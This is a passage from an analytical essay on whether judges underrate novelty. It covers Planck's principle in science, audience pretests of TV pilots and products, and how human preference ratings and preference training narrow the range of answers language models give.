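Messeri's own study, of 96 North American earth scientists, found that early adopters of the theory that continents move tended to be further into their careers, the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. Most geologists in the early 1960s still believed that the continents did not move. The few who had based their research on moving continents by 1963 were, on average, 19 years further into their careers than the others, and in 1964 the gap was 23 years. Evidence from the sea floor, the earth's magnetism and earthquakes then convinced many geologists in 1966 and 1967. As opinion shifted, the gap narrowed and then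 reversed. By the early 1970s, the great majority had accepted plate tectonics.

Messeri's explanation is that supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists, who are less committed to the old view, adopt it faster. The history of chemistry fits this account. Joseph Priestley rejected Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory all his life, but most chemists eventually accepted it. The historian H. Gilman McCann analyzed papers written between 1760 and 1795 and found that the first converts were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier. Younger authors became more likely to use the theory only after 1785, when most conversions took place. McCann also partly supported Planck, arguing that the rising average age of British scientists slowed acceptance in Britain among both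 young and old.

Even Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. The remark grew out of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics. That work was generally accepted little more than ten years after he first sought recognition for it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was 14 years older. Quantum theory, which Planck also helped to start, did not have to wait for its opponents to die either. Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals* argues that physicists soon took it seriously because a surprising experimental result had made it necessary.

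Younger scientists may still be more willing to use new ideas in their own work. Diverse Education describes a study in which Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for recently coined terms and found that early-career authors were more likely to try newer ideas. But this doesn't show how older scientists would judge other people's work, because a scientist can think well of a new method without having the time or need to learn it.

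### Funerals, newcomers and changes of mind

Sobchuk and Beheim think that studies of Planck's principle disagree partly because some measure the arrival of new people and others the departure of old ones. They separate these effects with a formula from population biology. Let $\bar\phi$ be the share of a field that accepts a theory. Over some period, people leave at rate $e$ and join at rate $i$, both as fractions of the original field, and a fraction $r = 1-e$ stays. Then

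$$R\,\Delta\bar\phi = i(\bar\phi_I - \bar\phi) - e(\bar\phi_E - \bar\phi) + r\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\phi_I$ and $\bar\phi_E$ are the shares of accepters among those who join and those who leave, $\bar\delta$ is the average change among those who stay, and $R$ is the size of the field afterwards relative to its size before.

For example, suppose that 20 of a field's 100 scientists accept a theory. Ten opponents die, ten young supporters join, and 27 of the remaining opponents change their minds. Acceptance rises from 20% to 57%. Of those 37 percentage points, 27 come from changes of mind, 8 from the newcomers and 2 from the deaths. If Planck's principle were literally true, changes of mind would contribute almost nothing. The example also shows that deaths can raise acceptance less than the arrivals that follow them, even when everyone who dies is an opponent.

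Sobchuk and Beheim applied the formula to the topics of 23,162 works of English-language fiction published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover of authors contributed more to the change in topics than individual authors changing what they wrote about, and the arrival of new authors contributed almost twice as much as the departure of old ones. But scientists should have more reason than novelists to change course, because no experiment can show a novelist that a topic is wrong.

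### Fields that lost a star

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests the claim about power by examining what happened to research fields after a leading scientist died early. Of the 12,935 elite academic life scientists in its pool, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

They started with the papers that each star had published as senior author in the last five years of life. They then used the software that finds related articles in the medical database PubMed to build a small subfield around each paper, which gave 3,076 subfields. For comparison, they found papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose senior author was a living star within five years of the dead scientist's age. These papers led to 31,142 comparison subfields. Publication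 in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

Relative to the comparison subfields, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers after the death, and everyone else published 8.6% more. (These figures leave out the star's own papers.) The growth came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. They worked on its central questions but drew more on research from outside it. Many of the additional papers became highly cited:

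| Later citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the bottom three rows of the citation ranking, covering the less-cited 75% of papers, are small enough to be chance.

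Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. After a star died, outsiders' output grew by about 13% in the subfields of stars with above-median citations and by only 4% in the others. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by rejecting their work, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH review committees in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals.

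After the deaths of the more eminent stars, their surviving collaborators may have made some fields harder for outsiders to enter. Outsiders' output rose by about 14% where none of these collaborators had recently sat on an NIH review committee and fell by about 8% where some had, although the second estimate is imprecise. Outsiders also made less headway in subfields whose papers were all closely related. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as suggestive because the fields may have differed in other ways and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

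This is good evidence that a dominant scientist's presence affects who works in a field, but weaker evidence that the scientist suppresses good ideas, because a death also leaves unfinished questions that outsiders can take up. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks. In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) say that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but doubt that stars are bad for science overall.

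The study also gives little support to the claim about age. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the estimate for older stars was small and imprecise. If old age were the main obstacle, we would expect the deaths of the oldest stars to open up their fields the most.

### Adapting to deep learning

A field can also change direction while its leaders are still working. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet performed far better than earlier programs at recognising images, and deep learning soon displaced much of traditional machine learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, in the decade before AlexNet. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

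Researchers stayed closer to their earlier work after productive years, with each additional paper in the previous year associated with about 3 more points of similarity. Teams that had worked together for longer also changed less. From 2013 on, being 10 points closer to one's earlier work was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Bao and colleagues conclude that successful researchers' reluctance to change "need not be irrational", because they had the most output to lose.

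However, the score doesn't measure resistance to deep learning very well. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and carried on would count as persistent without being an opponent of deep learning. Researchers whose earlier work was close to deep learning did tend to change slightly less. The link between productivity and persistence comes from data that pool the years before and after 2012, so it may describe how researchers usually behave rather than how they react to a revolution. When Bao and colleagues matched persistent researchers with similar but more adaptable ones, the citation gap was only about one percentile point and could have been due to chance.

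As with plate tectonics, the field itself changed quickly, before the older generation of researchers had died. The topics of papers at the two conferences grew steadily closer to those at ICLR, a conference that deep learning's pioneers founded in 2013.

### Good reasons to resist

Two scientists can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree for years. Suppose an older scientist starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a new theory and a younger one starts with even odds. Each new experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. After one experiment, the younger scientist gives the theory a 91% chance, while the older one gives it 9%. The older scientist reaches 50% after the second experiment and 91% after the third.

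Whether the older scientist is being reasonable depends on where the 99 to 1 odds came from. The blog post *Science Progresses One Funeral At A Time* suggests that older scientists remember the old theory's run of discoveries firsthand, while younger ones know those successes from textbooks and spend their careers confronting its failures. Both experiences are evidence, and each generation may give too much weight to its own. Experts may also become entrenched in familiar categories, which would lead them to underrate the new evidence itself.

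Geologists had good reasons to doubt Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. He had noticed that the continents fit together, but he was wrong about what moved them. Plate tectonics later explained the same observation by a different mechanism. Geologists took more than half a century after 1912 to accept that continents move, long enough for one generation to replace another, but most of them took only about five years after the decisive evidence of 1966 and 1967. The shorter period is the better test of whether they were irrational, although hostility towards Wegener may have discouraged people from looking for that evidence sooner.

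### The rejected ideas that nobody remembers

Histories of resistance mostly describe ideas that turned out to be right. Science for the Public's *Resistance to New Ideas*, for instance, includes evolution and the search for planets around other stars. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler began that search in the late 1980s despite warnings that it would destroy their careers, and took almost ten years to find their first planet. Such stories are memorable because the doubters were wrong. Fewer people remember that some geologists proposed that the continents fit together because the earth had expanded, and that other geologists were right to resist this theory.

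This *hindsight selection* makes judges look worse than they are. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 radical ideas, of which 20 are right. Experts reject 10 of the 20 right ideas and 960 of the 980 wrong ones. A historian who collects stories of rejected genius will find ten and may conclude that experts are hostile to novelty, although about 99% of their rejections were correct. The same ten stories would exist if the experts had accepted all the wrong ideas, so the stories can't show whether the experts were good judges.

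Hindsight can also make judges look better than they are. If opponents suppress a good idea for good, it won't appear among the vindicated ones. Studies of evolution, oxygen and plate tectonics can't detect this kind of failure because they all start from theories that were eventually accepted. Azoulay and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing fields in which a scientist had died, whether or not a new idea had succeeded there. A historian could similarly take a random sample of radical proposals from one year and follow all of them, including the forgotten ones.

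### From a field to one judge

A field can be slow to accept an idea even if every judge is fair. Someone has to run the decisive experiment, others have to learn the methods, and novel papers often take years to attract citations. Outsiders may also avoid a field led by a star scientist, so judges never see their ideas. Slow acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the people who first saw an idea underrated it.

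Fast acceptance of a theory is weak evidence that scientists judged it well at first. Suppose that everyone in a field initially rejects a good theory, but each year 30% of the remaining opponents change their minds. After five years, 83% of the field accepts it, and a historian would call that a quick and open-minded response. But if the same scientists had each rated the theory once, in the first week, every rating would have been negative. A person who compares two AI outputs gives that kind of early rating, usually with no later experiment to correct it.

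Such a rater has no field to defend, but prior beliefs are still a problem. A rater who has seen many strange outputs fail may reasonably doubt the next one, and a few seconds with it may not provide enough evidence to overcome that doubt, even if it is good.

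## Audience tests of new products and television shows

Television networks have to choose their new series in a few weeks. American networks have long relied on *pretests*, in which ordinary viewers rate a show before it airs. Manufacturers test new products in much the same way. Researchers can sometimes check how well these early reactions predicted what the public later watched or bought.

### How a pretest works

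The cheapest audience test is a *concept test*, in which people react to a written description. Brooks (1991), in *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, recommends a description of two to four paragraphs with no sales pitch. He had earlier run programme research at NBC. *Getting It On* (Brooks, 1983) explains that NBC dropped few ideas at this stage because a description is a poor substitute for a show.

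The main test of a new television show uses a *pilot*, or sample episode. In a theatre test, viewers turn a dial as they watch. At one testing firm, the dial had five positions from "like" to "dislike", and viewers pressed a red button when they would have changed the channel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab*. The firm overlaid the average responses of men and of women on the picture second by second, then handed out questionnaires. In a cable test, the network shows the pilot on a spare channel and phones the viewers afterwards. They watch at home, but other programmes they see before the call may affect their answers. TVWeek's *It's Time to Put Pilots to the Test* (2005) gives the usual sample as 400 or more viewers for each pilot.

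The questions cover the show as a whole, each character, and how much effort viewers would make to see another episode. Researchers then compare the answers with the averages for earlier pilots, as a former scheduler at NBC and Fox describes in the blog Revenge of the Masked Scheduler (2016).

### Three famous misjudgements

In 1989 NBC tested a pilot called *The Seinfeld Chronicles* on cable. The network typically recruited 400 households for each test at the time. Its researchers graded the show "weak", the lowest of three grades. Most NBC pilots got that grade, but one executive remembered this one as a "weak weak". In *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld*, Battaglio quotes the finding that no segment of the audience was eager to watch the show again. One viewer complained that "you can't get too excited about going to the Laundromat". NBC left the show off its autumn schedule.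 Executives who liked it gave up a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes, which began airing in May 1990. *Seinfeld* took another three years to reach the top five, and it has since earned $4 billion.

The viewers were partly right. They had said that Jerry needed better supporting characters, and the one creative change NBC asked for was to add a woman to the cast. Warren Littlefield, then second-in-command of NBC's entertainment division, describes this in TVWeek's *How 'Seinfeld' broke the mold* (2001). Even with the new character, Elaine, the show drew only half its main rival's audience in late 1992. NBC then moved it to the slot after *Cheers*, its biggest comedy, and advertised the move during the Super Bowl. The episode the test audience disliked did not include Elaine, and we can't know how the show would have done without her.

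The pilot of *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted dock worker, tested badly with audiences at two networks. ABC showed it to 400 people in a Hollywood theatre, who turned a dial between "very dull" and "very good". Gladwell reports in *Blink* that it scored in the low 40s out of 100, when a good comedy scored in the mid-70s. ABC turned the show down. CBS's test, with red and green buttons, was also discouraging, but CBS's president wanted to attract a more affluent, urban audience and took the risk of airing it. The first episode, in January 1971, got a 15% share of the audience, a distant third in its time slot. Viewers recommended the show to one another, it won three Emmys in May, and it was then the top-rated programme for five seasons, according to the Television Academy's *All in the Family*.

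Gladwell thinks the test viewers mistook their shock at the show for dislike. But EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues (TV)* mentions a suggestion that many of them enjoyed it and were ashamed to say so, because they agreed with opinions that were not respectable. That would make the score misleading even if the viewers had no bias against novelty. The head of the testing firm told The Christian Science Monitor that the producers took some advice from the test and made the central marriage warmer.

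The Aeron office chair is a better example because its makers measured comfort and appearance separately. From 1992, Herman Miller had people at local companies sit in prototypes for at least half a day and score both qualities from 1 to 10. Comfort scores rose from about 4.75 to above 8, passing the minimum of 7.5 that the company hoped for before launch. Appearance scores started between 2 and 3 and never rose above 6 during testing. The chair had a visible frame and see-through mesh where buyers expected thick cushions. Some of the facility managers who would have to order it advised covering it in solid fabric, but Herman Miller refused. By the end of the 1990s, the Aeron was the best-selling chair in the company's history, and Gladwell reports that its appearance now scores 8.

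Here too the test was half right, since the comfort score correctly indicated a good chair but the appearance score wrongly suggested that nobody would buy it. The two scores had nearly always gone together in Herman Miller's earlier tests, so the gap between them was a clue that something unusual was happening.

### Why the stories prove little

Suppose a network tests 1,000 pilots, 50 of which would become hits. The test passes 70% of the future hits and rejects 80% of the future flops.

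| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Future hits | 35 | 15 |
| Future flops | 190 | 760 |
| Hit rate | 15.6% | 1.9% |

A critic could point out that the test rejects 15 hits, or that 84% of the pilots that pass are flops. Neither criticism shows that the network would do better without the test. Pilots that pass are eight times as likely to be hits as pilots that fail.

The stories also change in the telling. Brooks says that most tales of hits that flopped in testing are distorted or false. *Hill Street Blues*, an innovative police drama, did get a poor response when viewers were asked whether they would watch it. But they liked some of its characters, and the producers made significant changes before it aired. If a weak test leads to improvements that make a show a hit, it looks like a failed prediction even though it helped. (Brooks made his living from such tests, so he had his own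 reasons to defend them.)

There is less systematic evidence than anecdote. Brooks cites a study at one network in which series with strong pilot tests were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with moderate tests, which did better than those with weak ones. He doesn't say how many series it covered. In the 1960s, a company that ran dial tests told Time that its system was 92% accurate, meaning that the tests weeded out all but 8% of the shows that would be unpopular. That figure doesn't count popular shows the tests wrongly rejected, so a test that rejected every pilot would score 100%.

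Networks also can't learn much about how the shows they reject would have done. Fox executives were so sure of an alien drama called *Them* that they accused the researchers of rigging its terrible results. The show never reached the schedule, so nobody found out who was right. The former scheduler's rule that a pilot rejected in testing "will never succeed" is partly true because most such pilots never air. The few that do have usually had determined supporters or major changes, so they don't represent the rest.

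A test score can also help cause the result it predicts. CBS barely promoted *All in the Family* before its first season because it had tested so poorly. If networks regularly give more advertising and better time slots to shows that test well, some of the correlation in Brooks's study comes from those decisions.

### How much success depends on other people

Even a perfect measure of what people like would miss some hits, because people copy one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, demonstrated this with a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some visitors chose without knowing what anyone else had done. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", each showing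 how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

The choices of visitors who chose independently measured each song's appeal. This was in effect an ideal pretest, since a large sample of the same kind of people as the eventual market judged the finished product. But in the worlds with download counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and different songs won in different worlds. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the page, success became more unequal and less predictable. Watts later wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that a song in the top five for appeal had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success. One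 song ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

A hit that tested badly may therefore owe its success to a lucky start, and might otherwise have flopped as the test predicted. This could apply to *All in the Family*, whose audience grew through word of mouth and an awards ceremony. The music experiment doesn't show whether novel songs were harder to predict than familiar ones, because the researchers did not compare the songs by novelty.

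### Are tests worse at judging novel products?

Littlefield believes that audience research rewards the familiar and rarely recognises originality. Brooks partly agrees, saying that viewers often give a low answer to "would you watch?" when a programme differs radically from what they are used to. But Revenge of the Masked Scheduler describes a frequent error in the other direction, in which science fiction and fantasy pilots test above the average for dramas and then fail more often than their scores suggest. Viewers rate the idea highly and the characters as mediocre, and the idea's appeal fades. Much science fiction is conventional, but these results are still hard to reconcile with a general dislike of strange premises.

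Viewers can also be more open than professionals. *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*, a Western with a female lead, was CBS's highest-testing show and an immediate success, though programme executives and advertisers hadn't wanted it. The reverse happened with *Seinfeld*, which made executives laugh but not viewers. The *Dr. Quinn* story comes from the network's research chief, in Broadcasting & Cable's *David Poltrack's Triumphs and Frustrations in TV Research*, and a research chief is as likely to remember his triumphs as a programmer is to remember the researchers' mistakes.

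The sitcom study described by UBC Sauder at least measured novelty. Ordinary viewers tended to prefer new shows that resembled existing ones, but the shows that survived were either very unusual or very conventional. If both findings hold, an audience test would underrate some unusual shows that last. But survival also depends on executives, who may keep an unusual show with poor ratings in the hope that it will become the next *Seinfeld*. The survival finding also contradicts the idea that moderate novelty does best, which had some support from film ratings and journal decisions.

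More direct evidence comes from *When do purchase intentions predict sales?* (2007), in which Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta combined many earlier studies of what people say they will buy. Stated intentions correlated more closely with purchases for existing products than for new ones, which supports the claim that novelty makes tests less accurate. But a "new" product can be a new brand of something familiar, such as shampoo, and a weaker correlation doesn't mean that people underrate new products on average, since they may overrate as many as they underrate. Berg's finding that circus managers undervalued unconventional acts is evidence of an error in one direction, though the managers were forecasting other people's reactions instead of reporting their own.

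Television data alone may never settle the question, because highly novel hits are so rare. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pilots in the earlier example are highly novel, and that 5% of both novel and familiar pilots are future hits. A test that passes 70% of all hits will wrongly reject 1.5 novel hits on average. A strongly biased test that passes 70% of familiar hits but only 40% of novel ones will reject 3, a difference of only one or two shows. NBC, which had 35 pilots in 1983, would need almost 30 years to test 1,000 at that rate. Either test will also reject 13 or 14 familiar hits, but people don't treat such cases as evidence of bias against a genre. *Bones*, for example, had an average test score and ran for more than ten seasons, yet no one cites it as evidence that audiences dislike crime dramas.

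### When people see it again

A pretest usually records a first reaction, but a series or a chair has to please people for years. Repeated exposure can raise liking by itself, as the bicycle experiment showed for ideas. If it raised liking equally for everything, first ratings would be too low but would still rank products correctly. The ranking would be wrong only if exposure raised liking more for novel products than for familiar ones.

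In *The Repeated Evaluation Technique (RET)* (2005), Claus-Christian Carbon and Helmut Leder asked people to rate the attractiveness of various car interiors, then to rate the same interiors on many other qualities, and then to rate their attractiveness again. Between the two attractiveness ratings, the highly innovative interiors improved relative to the conventional ones. Rating the other qualities made people examine each design closely, so the change may come from understanding as well as familiarity.

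How much ratings change as viewers see more episodes matters to anyone who relies on a single rating. For example, viewers might rate a conventional show 6.5 every time and a novel one 5 at first, with their rating of the novel show moving halfway towards 8 with each further episode. The novel show would reach 6.5 at the second episode and 7.25 at the third. Ratings taken after one episode would favour the conventional show by 1.5 points, but ratings taken after the third would favour the novel one.

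The Aeron's appearance scores rose in this way, but not necessarily for this reason. By the time people gave it an 8 for appearance, it had won a design award, appeared in films and inspired many imitations. Some raters may have grown used to the mesh, and others may have learned that fashionable companies owned it. The cause of the earlier rise in comfort scores is also unclear, because Herman Miller was improving the prototypes at the same time.

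Liking can also stay low or fall. Gladwell contrasts the Aeron with the Edsel, a 1950s Ford that people found ugly at first and still find ugly. The science fiction pilots began with high scores but lost their appeal once viewers tired of the premise. Both the Aeron and the Edsel looked strange, so neither a strange appearance nor one low rating is enough to tell whether people will come to like a product. A network could learn more by showing the same viewers three episodes over several weeks and tracking how their ratings change. It would need to do the same with a conventional show, in case the viewers were only getting used to the rating scale.

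## Ratings used to train and steer AI systems

Like test audiences watching a pilot, people who rate a chatbot's answers usually see each one only once. Their choices then influence everything the trained model writes. One possible side effect is *mode collapse*, in which a language model keeps giving the same kind of answer when many others would do. When researchers asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same pun about a flat tyre and a fork in the road each time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse happens partly because raters favour text that sounds typical, and training turns this mild preference into a strong one.

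### Measuring typicality bias

The argument starts from a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text and has had no further training. It assigns a probability to any piece of text, and Zhang and colleagues treat that probability as a measure of how typical the text is. For any one prompt, their formula for the reward of a response $y$ amounts to

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \varepsilon,$$

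where $u(y)$ is the response's real usefulness, $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The number $\alpha$ measures typicality bias. If it is zero, raters respond only to usefulness. If it is positive, the more probable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, they needed pairs of equally useful responses. In HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, they found 6,874 pairs that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With the Llama estimate, a response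 wins about 59% of the time when the difference in typicality is one standard deviation in its favour.

But one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, more complete or better written, and base models tend to give clumsy sentences a low probability. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, so matching the pairs on that too would have made a stronger test. Length may also matter. Raters are known to like long answers, and a long answer can have a higher average probability because later words in a text are often easier to predict than earlier ones. Some of the estimated bias is therefore probably a reasonable preference for better writing, and some may be a preference for length.

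Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one about 54 to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to control for, and one was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

All of these were ordinary answers to ordinary requests. An improbable answer in HelpSteer may only contain an odd phrase, and a new idea can be written in conventional sentences. Wording can even become more varied while content becomes less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base Olmo 3 language model with stories from its fully trained version. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of how much the stories differed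 in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Evidence that raters like probable text is therefore only indirect evidence about how they would judge an unprecedented design.

### How training sharpens a preference

Developers often don't let a model chase reward alone, because it may drift towards odd text that happens to score well. They train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

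The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The *KL divergence* measures how far the trained model's probabilities $q$ have moved, and $\beta$ is the weight on staying close. With a large $\beta$ the model changes little, and with a small one the reward dominates. The best possible solution has a known form:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now put the biased reward into this formula. The noise term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels. The typicality term becomes $e^{\alpha \log p(y)/\beta}$, which is just $p(y)$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Combining the two powers gives

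$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several responses are equally useful, they differ only in the first factor. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which makes common responses more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

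| $\gamma$ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.07% |

Halving $\beta$ raises $\gamma$ from 2 to 3, even if the raters' bias stays the same. Repeated training also raises the exponent. If developers train three times with $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, starting each time from the previous result, and the raters' taste doesn't change, the total exponent is 4. Joke C, which the base model told one time in ten, then appears about once in 1,400 times.

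A rare response can make up for the bias by being better. To keep its original share relative to joke A, joke C would need an advantage in usefulness of $\alpha \log 6$, or about $1.8\alpha$. A response a million times less probable than its rival would need $13.8\alpha$. The required advantage grows slowly but without limit, which would be bad for work without precedent. This assumes that the relationship Zhang and colleagues found in everyday answers holds unchanged for text far stranger than anything in their data.

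We also can't use their estimates of $\alpha$, such as 0.57, to calculate $\gamma$ for a real chatbot. They estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

### Other reasons why answers become alike

Preference training can wipe out variety even if raters have no typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard method greatly exaggerates the majority's preference. For example, suppose a base model uses two synonyms equally often and raters prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. The first word then leads by about 0.41 in the reward model, as in the earlier example, and if $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model will use it about 98% of the time. A typicality bias could still matter by affecting which word raters prefer.

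*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which would produce collapse even with perfect ratings.

Much of the loss of diversity can also happen before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues could follow Olmo 3 through each training stage because its developers released the intermediate versions. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning, averaging over 15 tasks. They tested Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

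| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its variety when it learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think and regained some of that variety by learning from a wider range of sources. Its preference stage then removed more than a third of what remained. Some of the preference labels came from GPT models, so human taste can't fully explain that drop either.

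Losing variety does no harm if the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, just 38% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of Python programming, so most of the missing variety there was mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the fall remained.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that fine-tuning on examples can either narrow or widen the range of a model's answers. The study divided the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near the human level, became too uniform after a little fine-tuning, and then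 recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models started with too much variety, and fine-tuning reduced it.

So collapse isn't inevitable, and good examples can repair it. This is encouraging for building chatbots that reflect the range of human opinion, but less helpful for open-ended search, because a model that matches the variety of existing human answers still hasn't produced anything outside that range.

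Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the model for five responses and the probability of each, instead of one response. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The trained model can evidently still produce the unusual answers. But the remedy might work whatever caused the loss of diversity, so its success doesn't confirm that the raters were responsible.

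### Raters without a settled preference

All these formulas assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. In one dataset, a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In another, a person gave the maximum harm score to a request for a way to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

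Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no opinion, and *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their conflicting scores, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

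In their other main result, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency didn't cancel out. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is also perfectly consistent.

A greeting and an unprecedented artifact may both be hard to rate, the greeting because it gives the rater almost nothing to judge and the artifact because it may have merits the rater can't recognise. The rater must still enter a number, which is then used in training like any other rating. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to construct their judgments when a scenario is new to them, but they did not test whether inconsistency increases with novelty.

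Raters can be inconsistent even on ordinary comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices between chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater with an 80% chance of picking their favourite each time, independently of their earlier choice, would be equally consistent. The researchers responded by testing their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better". This gives cleaner data, but if people are less sure about unfamiliar work, it will also remove a larger share of the comparisons that involve it.

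*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would return. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed.

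Between the rounds, the authors tuned an automated evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The second batch scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the gain disappeared after the authors subtracted the change in each researcher's score for the repeated idea (−0.16, confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). They concluded that tuning to one set of ratings had produced no lasting improvement.

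That correction works only if the researchers had become more generous towards ideas in general. If they instead liked the repeated idea more because they had read it before, as students did in the bicycle experiment, then it was a mistake to subtract the rise from the scores of ideas they were reading for the first time. The study doesn't settle which happened, but it does show that one rating from one expert is an unreliable target for training.

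It also offers some evidence against a general dislike of novelty. With the other ratings held constant, researchers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered more original, and whether an idea broke with the field's existing approach made no clear difference. However, the researchers were rating ideas in their own fields, and each person gave both the originality score and the overall score, so they may have rated some ideas as more original because they liked them.

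### Why open-ended search makes the problem worse

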